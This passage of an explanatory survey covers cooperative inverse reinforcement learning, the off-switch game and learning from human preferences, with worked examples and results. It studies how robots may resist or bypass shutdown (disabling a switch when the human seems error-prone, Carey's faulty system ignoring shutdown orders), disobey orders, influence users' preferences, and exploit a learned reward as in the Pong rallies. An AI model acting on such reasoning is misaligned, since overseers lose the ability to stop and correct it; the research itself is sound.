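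The human should make one of each when θ is between 41/92 (about 0.446) and 51/92 (about 0.554). Making two staples leads to 92 staples in total, worth 92(1 − θ), while making one of each leads to 51 of each, worth 51 whatever θ is. The two are equal when 92(1 − θ) = 51, which gives θ = 41/92, and the upper end of the range follows by symmetry. A robot that knows the human behaves this way would still give the same three responses, so neither player has a reason to change.

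A human's best response to a robot that runs IRL can therefore be to violate IRL's assumption about people. The theorem shows only that such games exist, and in this one the effect is small. θ falls inside the range about 11% of the time, and teaching raises the average total reward from 69 to about 69.3. The effect also depends on what the robot can make, a point raised as a question in one of the published reviews (NIPS, 2016). The robot produces 100 items if it divides its effort and only 90 if it specialises. If it had the same three options as the human, the human's efficient action would also teach the robot best.

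### Teaching on a grid

The gain was much larger in a simulation of robot navigation. A simulated human steered a robot around a grid for the first half of the time, and the robot moved on its own for the second half. The reward at each position was a weighted sum of 3 or 10 features, each centred on a point that both players knew. Only the human knew the weights, θ, and the robot inferred them with a standard form of IRL.

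Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared two ways of demonstrating. The "expert" went straight to the place with the highest reward and stayed there, so the robot learned where that place was and little else. The teaching policy chose the path τ that maximised

φ(τ) · θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

Here φ(τ) measures how much of each feature the path collects, and φ_θ is the amount the robot would expect to see from someone with weights θ. The first term is the reward along the path. The second penalizes a path that would mislead the robot about θ, and η sets the size of the penalty. In the paper's illustrated example, the teacher visited both areas of high reward instead of only the better one.

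They tested both policies on 500 randomly drawn values of θ for each number of features. The main measure was regret, the reward the robot lost because it had to act on its own estimate of θ instead of the true value:

| | Expert, 3 features | Teacher, 3 features | Expert, 10 features | Teacher, 10 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | 11.3 | 0.2 | 16.1 | 4.3 |
| Squared error in θ | 9.7 | 1.0 | 15.3 | 13.3 |

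These figures come from the June 2016 version of the paper; the final version replaced the table with a bar chart. Teaching cut regret by 98% with 3 features and by 73% with 10. With 10 features, the robot's estimate of θ was almost as far off after teaching as after the expert demonstration, yet the robot lost far less reward because it had learned enough about the parts of θ that affected where it should go.

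Both "humans" in this experiment were programs, and the teacher had an exact model of how the robot would interpret its path. The results show how much a person could gain by teaching a robot that runs IRL, but not whether people would or could teach this way.

### When the human does not follow the plan

The coordinator in the proof can hand the human a decision rule and rely on the human to follow it. In June 2016, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wrote that programming a person this way "may not be feasible in reality", and in the final version they called it "clearly infeasible". They left for future work the question of how two independent players could arrive at compatible policies.

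The cooking game shows how much the players may have to agree on. The human wants either a sandwich, made from meat and two portions of bread, or a soup, made from meat, bread and two portions of tomatoes. The robot doesn't know which, so it starts with the meat. In the best solution that Malik and colleagues found, a human who wants soup prepares tomatoes, and a human who wants a sandwich does nothing. Doing nothing wastes a turn, but preparing bread would leave the robot unsure, because both dishes need it. The robot infers from the pause that the human wants a sandwich, since a human who wanted soup would have prepared tomatoes.

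Players who followed this kind of solution always made the right dish, while the IRL approach failed up to half the time. But the robot's success depended on the human's cooperation. In another test, with simulated humans and several kinds of robot, the pair succeeded more than 90% of the time when the human taught. When the human ignored the robot's need to learn, they succeeded about 70% of the time, or 40% if the human also made random errors. In a small pilot study, Malik and colleagues found some evidence that real people teach when they work with a robot.

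A robot may not know whether a human is just trying to do a task or also trying to teach it. Milli and Dragan (2019) proved in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* that, in any game where the human and robot share a payoff, a robot that interprets the human's actions literally is more robust to being wrong about the human than one that expects to be taught.

Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, found a danger in the literal reading. In their example, a person and a robot are building one of two Tetris shapes out of blocks. Call the shapes A and B. The next block has to go at the side for A, but for B it can go at the side or on top. A person who wants B and isn't thinking about the robot will put it at the side half the time. A block at the side is therefore only twice as likely from someone who wants A as from someone who wants B. If the robot's prior probability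 for A was b, its new probability is

b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b)

When b is less than 1/3, this is still less than 1/2, so the robot builds B. Someone who wants A can put the block exactly where A needs it and still get B. Putting it on top would be even stronger evidence for B, so the person has no way to correct the robot, although both have acted reasonably. A robot that expects to be taught avoids this problem because it reasons that a person who wanted B would have put the block on top to prevent confusion, so a block at the side must mean A.

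Both results can be true because the studies measured different things. Milli and Dragan looked at what happens when the robot has the wrong model of the human, while Lazarski and Fisac looked at how much a person can influence the outcome. A robot that expects to be taught is easier to steer for people who know how it will interpret them, but people who don't may mislead it by accident.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) addresses the coordination problem in CIRL and related games, now more commonly called assistance games. The human and the assistant play a one-step game many times, and each learns separately. In the long run, they earn at least about 63% of what the best pair of policies in hindsight would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, which complexity theorists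 widely believe to be false. The guarantee holds only if the human also runs a learning algorithm, which plans for both players and then carries out the human's half of the plan. The assistant also sees the reward it earned in each round, unlike the coordinator in the 2016 proof.

### A reward that the human knows and never changes

In a CIRL game, the human knows θ exactly from the start. Leike and colleagues objected that people who could observe their own reward function could give it to the robot and train it with ordinary reinforcement learning. In their view, part of the difficulty is that people are not aware of all their preferences.

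CIRL games avoid this trivial solution only by restricting what the human can say. The human in the office-supply game has three possible actions and no other way to communicate. Malik and colleagues likewise assumed that the human could not name the recipe, to reflect people's difficulty in specifying what they want. The model thus represents people's incomplete knowledge of what they want as a limit on what they can communicate. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes a later variant in which the human does not initially know their own preferences, though these still exist and define the target.

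The same work points out that preferences also change, through learning and reflection or because a person decides to change them. This matters more when the robot can cause the change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) shows that training methods built on fixed preferences can reward an AI system for influencing what its users want in ways they may not endorse. It also compares eight definitions of alignment that allow for changing preferences, and finds that each either permits unwanted influence or makes the system too cautious. In a CIRL game, the human's preferences, θ, are constant by definition, so the model cannot describe a robot that earns more reward by making them easier to satisfy.

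*The Specification Trap* (2025) questions whether θ exists. If some human values cannot be compared on a single scale, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued, then there is no "true utility function" for the robot to estimate. A CIRL robot cannot detect this, because its probabilities always add up to 1. It will settle on whichever values of θ fit the evidence best, even if none of them is right.

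Hadfield-Menell accepted much of this in the AXRP interview, describing CIRL as the "simplest base case" of an assistance game. The real situation involves many people, changing rewards and much that nobody can observe. He saw assistance games mainly as a tool for analysis, and did not expect that building current systems to solve them would by itself do much to reduce existential risk.

### From a reward function to a prior

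Leike and colleagues also objected that CIRL replaces the problem of specifying a reward function with that of specifying a prior over reward functions. The definition of the game includes the probabilities P₀ but no account of where a designer would get them.

Suppose a designer models Wiener's bottle factory on the office-supply game and lets θ stand for how much the owner prefers large bottles to small ones. No value of θ then represents an owner who wants no more bottles. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the evidence, so a possibility that starts at zero stays at zero, and the controller would have to interpret a halt order as an unusual message about bottle sizes. Giving the possibility a small probability is better but may not be enough. In the block-building example, the person's only evidence would not persuade a robot that read the person literally and gave shape A a probability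 of less than 1/3.

A prior still leaves a designer more room for error than a single reward function, because it only has to give the right reward function enough weight for the evidence to identify it. How hard this is depends on how many things people might want, and most early experiments kept that number very small. According to *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), earlier studies used around ten possible goals or fewer.

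Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Working with a simulated human, it reduced the number of building actions the human took from 200 to 158 and built about 27% of the target house itself. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with its help. In one case, the assistant built the walls too high. When the human broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant inferred the right height and removed the rest. It treated the correction as evidence about the goal, which is what CIRL was meant to achieve. But the assistant's prior over goals was accurate by construction, because the houses used for training and testing came from the same collection, and no such collection exists for everything people might want.

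Language models make it possible to describe a much wider range of goals. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies the framework to assistants that can ask their users questions, and represents each possible intention as ordinary text. The assistant's behaviour is optimal only relative to its model of the user, so the accuracy of that model matters as much as it did in the cooking game.

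Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ended their paper by returning to Wiener. They thought it better to design machines that "provably converge to the right purpose as they go along" than to give a machine a specific purpose. Their theorems do not prove convergence. The robot in the office-supply game only narrows θ down to a range. It then acts on the average and makes its 50 or 90 items without further human input, so nobody can correct it if the average is misleading. Other CIRL games let the human keep acting throughout, but even then the theorems prove only that the robot can act well on its current belief, not that this belief will approach the truth.

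The model also assumes that the robot is trying to maximise the human's reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared this with the economics of employment, where an employer must design incentives because employees have desires of their own. In AI, they wrote, "misalignment arises entirely from the information asymmetry", because designers who could write down the correct reward function could program it into the machine. The model therefore covers Wiener's concern about a machine with the wrong purpose when its designers could not state the right one, but not when training gives the machine some other goal, because such a machine would not be playing a cooperative game.

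## The off-switch game: shutdown treated as the value of information

The robot in the office-supply game makes its 50 or 90 items without giving the human a chance to object. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the human an off switch and the robot a way to disable it. They then worked out when a robot that serves the human but is unsure what the human wants would leave the switch enabled.

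### Acting, stopping or asking

Suppose a robot assistant is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for its owner, Alice. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, took this example from Russell. Booking the hotel is action a, and it is worth Uₐ to Alice. She knows this number, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first and has three options:

- a: book at once, bypassing Alice. Disabling the off switch is one way to do this.
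- s: switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- w(a): propose the booking and wait. Alice then either presses the off switch or lets the robot go ahead.

The robot's goal is to maximise Alice's utility, so a single number gives the payoff for both of them:

| Robot's choice | Alice presses the switch | Alice does not press it |
|---|---|---|
| w(a): propose and wait | 0 | Uₐ |
| a: book at once | Uₐ | Uₐ |
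| s: switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Alice's decision makes a difference only in the first row. Let π(Uₐ) be the probability that she lets the robot go ahead when the booking is worth Uₐ. The robot's incentive to leave the decision to her is then

Δ = E[π(Uₐ) Uₐ] − max{E[Uₐ], 0}

where E stands for the average over the robot's beliefs. The first term is the expected value of waiting, and the second is the best the robot could do without Alice. If Δ is positive, the robot should keep its off switch working and wait. If Δ is negative, it should book at once or switch itself off, whichever is worth more.

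For example, suppose the robot thinks the booking is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Suppose also that Alice is rational, meaning that she presses the switch exactly when the booking would be bad for her. The robot's options are then worth:

- booking at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2
- switching itself off: 0
- proposing and waiting: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

So Δ = 6 − 2 = 4.

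Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that Δ is never negative when the human is rational, and is positive whenever the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. They compared waiting with acting at once and with switching off. In the example, waiting gains 0.4 × 10 = 4 over acting at once because it avoids the bad outcomes, and 0.6 × 10 = 6 over switching off because it keeps the good ones. Δ is the smaller of these two gains, and neither can be negative.

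The result holds even for a very confident robot. If the robot is 99% sure that Alice would like the hotel, booking at once is worth 9.8 and waiting is worth 9.9. The incentive to wait has shrunk to 0.1 but is still positive.

A robot with a fixed objective has no such incentive. As in the office-supply game, an agent that will learn nothing more about the reward can act on its average. If a designer used this shortcut here and told the robot that the booking is worth exactly 2, the robot would expect 2 from booking at once and 2 from waiting for a rational Alice, so Δ would be 0. If it expected her to press the switch by mistake one time in a hundred, waiting would be worth only 1.98, and the robot would do better to disable the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that, for a robot certain of Uₐ, waiting is optimal only if the human is perfectly rational. This applies to Omohundro's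 chess robot, which is certain that playing chess is good.

### Why free information never hurts

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described their reasoning as exactly analogous to a standard theorem of decision theory. The theorem says that someone who can learn something for free before making a choice should expect to do at least as well by learning it first as by choosing immediately. The statistician I. J. Good published the best-known proof in 1967. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the idea to a 1931 article by Hosiasson and an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey.

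In symbols, let f range over the available options and E over the things the agent might learn, with p(E) the probability of learning E. Then

Σ p(E) × max over f of E[f | E] ≥ max over f of E[f]

The left side is the expected value of learning first and then choosing the best option, and the right side is the expected value of choosing now. The left side cannot be smaller, because the agent can always ignore what it learned and choose as it would have before. The left side is larger if something the agent might learn would change its choice.

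In the hotel example, a rational Alice's response reveals whether Uₐ is positive or negative. A robot that knew the sign of Uₐ would make the same choice she does, so letting her decide is as good as learning the sign and then choosing. The 4 units of Δ are the value of that information to the robot.

Getting the information must also carry no penalty. If the robot had to wake Alice in the middle of the night, with a penalty of 5, waiting would be worth only 1 and the robot would book without asking. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* lists penalty-free feedback as one of three assumptions behind the result, along with a rational human and a game played only once. Minor changes to these assumptions can produce a robot that resists correction.

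The gain disappears if the switch works at random, because a random shutdown is as likely to stop a good booking as a bad one, so the robot learns nothing from it. Suppose lightning, not Alice, shuts down the waiting robot half the time. Waiting is then worth half of 2, or 1, and Δ is −1. More generally, if the robot gets to act with a fixed probability p, waiting is worth p × E[Uₐ], which is never more than the better of acting and switching off.

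Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered the shutdown button in *Corrigibility* essentially analogous to this random switch. Soares and colleagues had modelled the button press as unrelated to how good the agent's action was. On this reading, that would explain why they could at best make the agent indifferent to the button. To get a positive incentive to allow shutdown, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues needed a robot that was unsure what the human wanted and a human whose decisions depended on those wants.

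### When the human makes mistakes

Real people sometimes stop a machine that is doing the right thing, or fail to stop one that isn't. To model this, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a "noisily rational" human, who lets the robot go ahead with probability

π(Uₐ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Uₐ/β))

The number β measures how unreliable the human is. As β approaches 0, the human becomes rational, and as it grows, the human's decisions approach random chance. With β = 2, Alice would misjudge a booking worth +10 or −10 less than 1% of the time, but one worth +1 or −1 about 38% of the time. This is a fairly optimistic model of human error, because most mistakes happen when little is at stake.

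To see how errors affect the incentive, let e be the probability that Alice makes the wrong decision about the hotel. Waiting is now worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

This is more than the 2 from booking at once only if e is below 0.4, which is also the probability that booking is a mistake. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as here, a robot that favours booking should defer only if Alice is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. A robot that is 99% sure that booking is right should therefore stop asking once her error rate reaches 1%.

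Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered it irresponsible to give an off switch to a toddler riding alone to preschool in an autonomous car. The car has little doubt that it should drive there safely. The toddler might notice that something is wrong with the car but could hardly work out what, or what to do about it. Because the robot's uncertainty is low and the human's error rate is high, Δ is negative, and most people would agree that the car should keep driving.

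They also derived a formula for Δ when the robot's belief about Uₐ is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

Δ = σ² E[π′(Uₐ)] − |μ| Pr(C)

C is the event that the human overrides the robot's best guess, for instance by stopping an action that the robot expected to be good. The second term is what the robot would lose if these overrides happened at random. The slope π′ measures how much more likely the human is to let the robot go ahead as the action gets better, so the first term is what the robot gains because the human's decisions track Uₐ. If lightning causes the shutdown, the slope is zero and so the first term is too. With μ = 2 and a shutdown half the time, the formula then gives −2 × 0.5 = −1, as before.

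The formula also shows that the incentive fades quickly as the robot becomes more certain. With a perfectly rational human and μ = 2, Δ is about 3.1 when σ = 10 but only about 0.008 when σ = 1. At σ = 1, even a very small human error rate makes Δ negative. If μ is negative and the human is too unreliable, the robot switches itself off instead of asking. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extended the calculation to any belief and any pattern of human error.

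### The cost of too much uncertainty

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that making a robot as uncertain as possible, in order to keep the off switch safe, makes it less useful. In their example, a designer knows from market research how much customers in general value an action, and each customer can give the robot a rough estimate of the action's value to them. The designer could keep the robot uncertain and raise Δ by programming it to treat these estimates as less reliable than they are. But the average value of the game to the customer is highest when the robot's uncertainty matches the evidence it has.

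A small example shows why. Suppose there are two hotels, one worth +10 to Alice and the other −10. The robot can propose only one of them, and Alice can only accept or refuse. If the robot uses what it knows about her, it picks the right hotel 90% of the time. A robot that ignores this evidence picks at random:

| | Booking at once | Proposing and waiting | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot uses the evidence | 8 | 9 | 1 |
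| Robot ignores the evidence | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Ignoring the evidence gives the robot five times as much incentive to ask, but Alice ends up with 5 instead of 9, because vetoing a bad hotel doesn't get her a good one. With three hotels, only one of them good, a robot that picked at random would earn her 3.3 on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues likewise found that the loss grew with the number of actions available, and argued that incentives for human oversight will be harder to create as an AI system's decisions become more complex.

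"The Off-Switch Game" concluded that designers should represent the robot's uncertainty accurately, because an overconfident robot is hard to correct and an underconfident one is ineffective. The off switch therefore depends on a good estimate of how much the robot doesn't know, which may be as difficult to get right as the objective itself.

### Two different reasons not to resist

The off-switch game and safe interruptibility both remove an incentive to resist shutdown. A safely interruptible agent learns to act as if nobody will ever interrupt it again, whereas a robot in the off-switch game takes into account that the human may stop it and still prefers to leave the switch working.

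| | Safe interruptibility | Off-switch game |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent learns about its goal from a press | Nothing | The action is probably bad for the human |
| The reward function | Correct by assumption | Known to the human but not to the robot |
| The human's reasons for pressing | Can be anything | Must usually be good |
| What the agent would give up to keep the switch working | Nothing | Anything up to Δ |

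On the last point, the off-switch game fills a gap in both safe interruptibility and Armstrong's indifference. In the hotel example, the robot would give up almost 4 units of Alice's utility to keep the switch working, because it would still do better than by booking at once. The game also deals with the kind of agent Omohundro and Yudkowsky had in mind, which can foresee a shutdown and act before anyone reaches the button. Foresight does no harm here, because a robot that expects a well-informed person to press the button has a reason to welcome it.

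In Wiener's bottle factory, a controller built on the off-switch game would treat the owner's order to halt as evidence that more bottles have negative value, provided it had allowed for that possibility. It would therefore not go back to making bottles after the interruption.

This advantage has a drawback. The off-switch robot's willingness to stop depends on its estimate of the human's judgement, and people may need the switch most when that estimate is wrong. By contrast, Orseau and Armstrong proved their results for every rule about when to interrupt, so their guarantee would hold even if the operator pressed the button at random.

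### Competence and remaining uncertainty

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017), which shares three of the off-switch paper's four authors, examines this problem. In its model, a human gives a robot a series of orders, and the robot uses them to learn what the human wants. The paper proves that the best robot obeys every order only if the human is perfectly rational. In simulations with an imperfect human, the robot disobeyed more often as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best. It also earned the human more reward than a robot that always obeyed.

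The off-switch game gives the robot a reason to defer only while it has something to learn. A robot that has correctly learned everything about Alice's taste in hotels does little harm by booking without asking, but a robot with a wrong model of her can become just as certain. Milli and colleagues found that a robot obeyed less than it should if its model left out something the human cared about, and obeyed more if the model included irrelevant features. They recommended that robots err on the side of obedience for now.

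Neth calculated how little human error it takes for the robot to stop deferring. Suppose the robot thinks the hotel's value to Alice is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 90. Booking at once is worth 40, and asking a rational Alice is worth 40.5. But her answer might be misleading because she is lying or mistaken about what she wants, or because the robot mishears her. If this happens with probability e, asking is worth 40.5 − 41e, which is less than 40 once e exceeds about 1.2%.

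Neth also pointed out that Good's theorem still holds for this robot. With an error rate of 2%, the robot loses nothing by listening to Alice's answer, but it would book the hotel whatever she said. The theorem gives an agent a reason to listen to the human, but not a reason to do what the human decides, which is what deferring requires. In the original game, a robot that listens also defers, because a rational human's answer is never misleading. If the answer can be misleading, the robot's behaviour depends on its prior, and Neth argued that a correct prior is presumably as hard to specify as a correct reward function.

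Rationality is not enough if the human lacks information that the robot has. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, gave the example of a robot that helps someone delete files. The person knows which of two versions of an operating system the computer runs, and the robot knows which version the deletion code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

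| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the robot always asks, the person does best to refuse on the old system and agree on the new one, for an average of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the robot runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, so the best plan has the robot bypassing a perfectly rational person half the time. Garber and colleagues also found cases where giving the human more information made the robot defer less. This is a serious gap because the long-term concern is about AI systems that know far more than the people supervising them.

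The robot's uncertainty must also be about the right thing. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes an AI system that can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. In 10% of cases, a sign error in the system's code makes it count the −50 as +54. The risky action then looks better than the safe one whatever the human wants, so the system has nothing to learn from an order to shut down and ignores it. The resulting losses are so large that no strategy gives the human a positive expected reward.

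In Carey's example, hard-coding the system to obey shutdown orders solves the problem and gives the human an average of 0.9. But the fix fails if the system can avoid situations where the button works, because a faulty system expects to gain by avoiding them. Carey concluded that the theorems are "no substitute for a working shutdown button" unless designers get all the relevant parts of the system right.

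## Learning from human preferences: hard-to-specify goals treated as an experiment

The robot in the off-switch game gets one piece of information from Alice, her decision about one hotel. Training a real system takes far more information. In deep RL, where neural networks choose the actions, an agent may need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice. Christiano and colleagues trained their Atari agents for 50 million steps, or more than 900 hours at 15 steps a second, which is too long for a person to rate every move.

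Christiano and colleagues measured how much human feedback deep RL needs when the agent cannot see the reward. They took tasks that already had a reward function, hid it from the agent, and trained the agent on human judgements instead. They then used the hidden function to score the agent. If an agent trained on 700 judgements scores about as well as one that saw the true reward, 700 judgements are enough to communicate that task.

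Each judgement is a comparison between two short clips of the agent's behaviour. To relate these comparisons to rewards, Christiano and colleagues said that a reward function generates a person's preferences if the person always prefers the clip with the higher total reward over its steps. Where no reward function existed, as for a backflip, they described the goal in words and judged the result by watching it.

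### The training loop

The method uses two neural networks. One is the agent's policy. The other is the reward model, written r̂, which turns what the agent observed and did at each step into a number. Three processes run side by side:

1. The policy acts in the environment, and an RL algorithm adjusts it to collect as much predicted reward as possible.
2. A program picks pairs of clips from this behaviour and sends them to a person, who compares them.
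3. Supervised learning adjusts the reward model to fit all the comparisons so far.

The updated reward model then goes back to the first process, so the agent learns while its goal keeps changing. For this reason, Christiano and colleagues chose policy-gradient algorithms, which shift the policy step by step towards actions that earned more reward. Other researchers had already used these algorithms with changing rewards.

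The program trains several reward models, usually three, each on a different random sample of the comparisons, and uses them to choose which clips to show a person. It draws ten times as many pairs as it needs, has each model predict which clip the person will prefer, and keeps the pairs on which the predictions differ most. If the three models put the chance that the person prefers the first clip at 90%, 50% and 10%, the person's answer will show that at least one of them is wrong. If all three put it at 80%, the answer will probably change the models little.

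In the robotics tasks, a quarter of the comparisons came from the random movements of an untrained policy. The rest came during training, at a falling rate that had halved after two million steps. This schedule gave the agent a usable reward model early and left some comparisons for behaviour that appeared later.

The person can choose either clip, call it a tie or click "can't tell". The program counts a tie as half a vote for each clip and discards a "can't tell". The clips lasted one to two seconds, and people took three to five seconds to answer.

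### From comparisons to a reward

To fit the reward model, the program needs a rule that turns predicted rewards into predicted choices. Let R₁ and R₂ be the totals of r̂ over the two clips. The predicted probability that the person prefers clip 1 is

P̂(1 ≻ 2) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used since 1952 to turn paired comparisons into scores. Chess ratings are similar in that the gap between two players' ratings predicts how likely each is to win.

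Take the warehouse robot again. Suppose the current reward model gives 1 for each step of carrying and 0.6 for each step of sorting, and a person compares five steps of carrying with five steps of sorting. The totals are 5 and 3, so the model predicts that the person will prefer the carrying clip with probability

exp(5) / (exp(5) + exp(3)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2)) ≈ 0.88

The prediction depends only on the gap between the totals. Adding 10 to the reward for every step would raise both totals by 50 and leave the prediction at 0.88. Comparisons therefore cannot determine the zero point of the reward, so the program rescales r̂ to an average of zero before the agent uses it.

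Training then changes r̂ to reduce the loss, which measures how badly the predictions fit the answers:

loss = −Σ [μ₁ ln P̂(1 ≻ 2) + μ₂ ln P̂(2 ≻ 1)]

The sum runs over all the comparisons. If the person chose clip 1, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0, and for a tie both are ½. In the warehouse, a vote for the carrying clip adds −ln 0.88, or about 0.13, to the loss. A vote for the sorting clip adds about 2.13, and training would then raise the reward for sorting relative to carrying. A single answer doesn't show which of the five steps the person liked, but from hundreds of clips the model can learn which situations tend to appear in the preferred ones.

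People also sometimes choose the wrong clip when the better one is obvious. Under the plain formula, a wrong answer has almost no chance of occurring when the totals differ by 10, so one careless click would add 10 to the loss. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers are random. This limits the loss from such a click to about 3 and stops a few mistakes from distorting the reward model.

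### Hiding the reward from the agent

Standard RL tasks reveal part of their goal. For example, an episode often ends when a simulated robot falls over, which can teach an agent that falling matters. Christiano and colleagues replaced these endings with a penalty in the hidden reward, so the agent could learn about falling only from the comparisons. In the Atari games, they covered the score, as well as the count of enemy ships in BeamRider and the speedometer in the driving game Enduro.

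Christiano and colleagues also removed the original robotics tasks' penalty on large torques (strong twisting forces at the robot's joints) from the reward, because a viewer cannot see torque. This made the comparison with ordinary RL fair, but it also meant that a person could see every part of the robotics goals.

The contractors who compared the clips were also told the goal. For the one-legged Hopper robot, they had written instructions to prefer movement to the right and to break ties by the robot's height. For the Atari games, they had to play for five minutes and then follow a short guide to good and bad play. As in CIRL, the people knew the reward but the agent did not. A longer version of the paper describes the method as a special case of CIRL in which the human can only state preferences. The experiments thus measure how efficiently people can pass on a goal they already understand.

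### Results on simulated robots

Christiano and colleagues used eight robotics tasks, including balancing a pendulum and making a four-legged "Ant" run. For each task, they trained one agent on 700 human comparisons and others on 350, 700 or 1,400 synthetic comparisons. A program made the synthetic comparisons and always picked the clip with more true reward. The benchmark was ordinary RL with the true reward.

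With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched ordinary RL on all eight tasks, although training was less stable. With 1,400 synthetic comparisons, it did slightly better than RL with the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggested that the learned reward was easier to learn from because it also rewards behaviour that usually comes before a high reward.

Depending on the task, human comparisons ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to just as efficient, so 700 human comparisons were at worst as useful as about 350 synthetic ones. On the Ant task, human feedback worked significantly better than synthetic feedback. The instructions told people to prefer a robot that was standing upright, and this was more useful guidance than a similar bonus in the task's own reward function.

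The paper has less evidence about learning from real people than about the algorithm itself. For the robot tasks, each result with synthetic feedback is an average of five runs, while each result with human feedback comes from a single run. On two of the eight tasks, one of the paper's authors gave the human feedback. Reviewers also had doubts about how much the synthetic feedback could show.

### Results on Atari games

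The seven Atari games were harder. The agents saw only the screen, and the human runs used 5,500 comparisons each. The results varied widely between games:

| Game | Result compared with RL on the true score |
|---|---|
| BeamRider and Pong | Matched it or came close with 3,300 synthetic comparisons |
| Seaquest | Nearly reached it with synthetic comparisons, but more slowly |
| Q*bert | Nearly reached it with synthetic comparisons, but did not get past the first level with human ones |
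| Space Invaders | Never matched it, but often passed the first level |
| Breakout | Never matched it, but reached a score of 20, or 50 with enough comparisons |
| Enduro | Beat it with human comparisons, but learned with difficulty from synthetic ones |

On most games, human comparisons did about as well as the same number of synthetic ones or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer synthetic comparisons. They failed on Q*bert, and Christiano and colleagues thought this might be because clips of a second or two from that game can be hard to follow.

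In Enduro, the score rewards overtaking other cars, which an agent that drives at random seldom manages, so ordinary RL has little to learn from. The synthetic comparisons had the same weakness because they came from the score. The human contractors, however, tended to prefer any progress towards passing a car, which gave the agent smaller steps to learn.

Both companies published accounts of the work in June 2017. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017), in *Learning through human feedback*, described the Enduro result as superhuman, but wrote that in a couple of games, including Q*bert and Breakout, the system "failed to work at all". The paper is less negative about Breakout, reporting substantial improvement from synthetic comparisons.

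The 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips that people compared contain 275,000 steps, or about 0.55% of the 50 million that an agent played. The paper's abstract gives the share as less than 1%, while the abstract on the conference's website gives it as about 0.1%. Christiano and colleagues calculated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage, and that the computing for one Atari run cost about $25. They argued that because the two costs were already similar, cutting the number of comparisons further would bring diminishing returns.

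### A backflip without a reward function

The backflip tested the method on the kind of task it was meant for, one for which nobody has a reward function. The Hopper robot learned to flip over backwards, land upright and repeat from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the agent gathered about 70 hours of simulated experience in the meantime.

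Two other behaviours had no existing reward function. A two-legged robot called Half-Cheetah learned from 800 comparisons to move forward on one leg. In Enduro, an agent learned from about 1,300 comparisons to drive level with other cars instead of passing them, although it made mistakes when the background changed.

OpenAI staff also spent two hours writing a reward function for the backflip by hand. It multiplies the speed of backward rotation by a factor that grows with the robot's height and depends on two smaller terms. The robot trained on it did flip, but its backflip was "a lot less elegant" than the one learned from an hour of comparisons. The backflip was therefore hard to specify only in the sense that writing a formula took longer and gave a worse result.

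This part of the evidence also has no independent measure. The paper's authors supplied the comparisons for all three behaviours and then judged the videos themselves. The demonstration is convincing because anyone can see that the robot lands a backflip, but a goal whose success was less obvious would have needed a different test.

### What happened when the feedback stopped

Christiano and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the method one at a time, using synthetic comparisons, to find out which parts mattered. Some mattered less than expected. For example, in some tasks, choosing the clips on which the reward models disagreed worked worse than choosing clips at random.

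Comparisons had a clearer advantage over scores on the robotics tasks. When the program gave the reward model the true total reward for each clip instead of a preference, the results were much worse, probably because the size of the rewards varies so much that exact totals are hard to predict. On Atari, where the rewards effectively had only three values (positive, zero or negative), neither kind of feedback was consistently better.

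If people had compared single frames instead of clips, the robotics agents would have needed significantly more comparisons to do equally well. Longer clips gave the reward model more information per comparison but less per frame. People needed some time to understand even a very short clip, so cutting clips below one or two seconds saved them little effort.

In the most revealing test, the researchers collected all the comparisons at the beginning, before the agent had learned anything. Some agents trained this way on Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to extremely long rallies. The reward model had captured only part of the true reward. A beginner at Pong mostly loses points, so the model may have learned much more about losing than about winning from the early clips.

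Leike and colleagues explained why this happens. As the agent improves, it reaches situations that no one has compared, and the reward model overestimates the reward for some of them. RL trains the agent to seek out those situations because r̂ is highest there, so the agent uses its skill to do things its trainers didn't want. When comparisons continue during training, a person sees clips of the endless rallies and can mark them as worse than winning a point, which changes the reward model.

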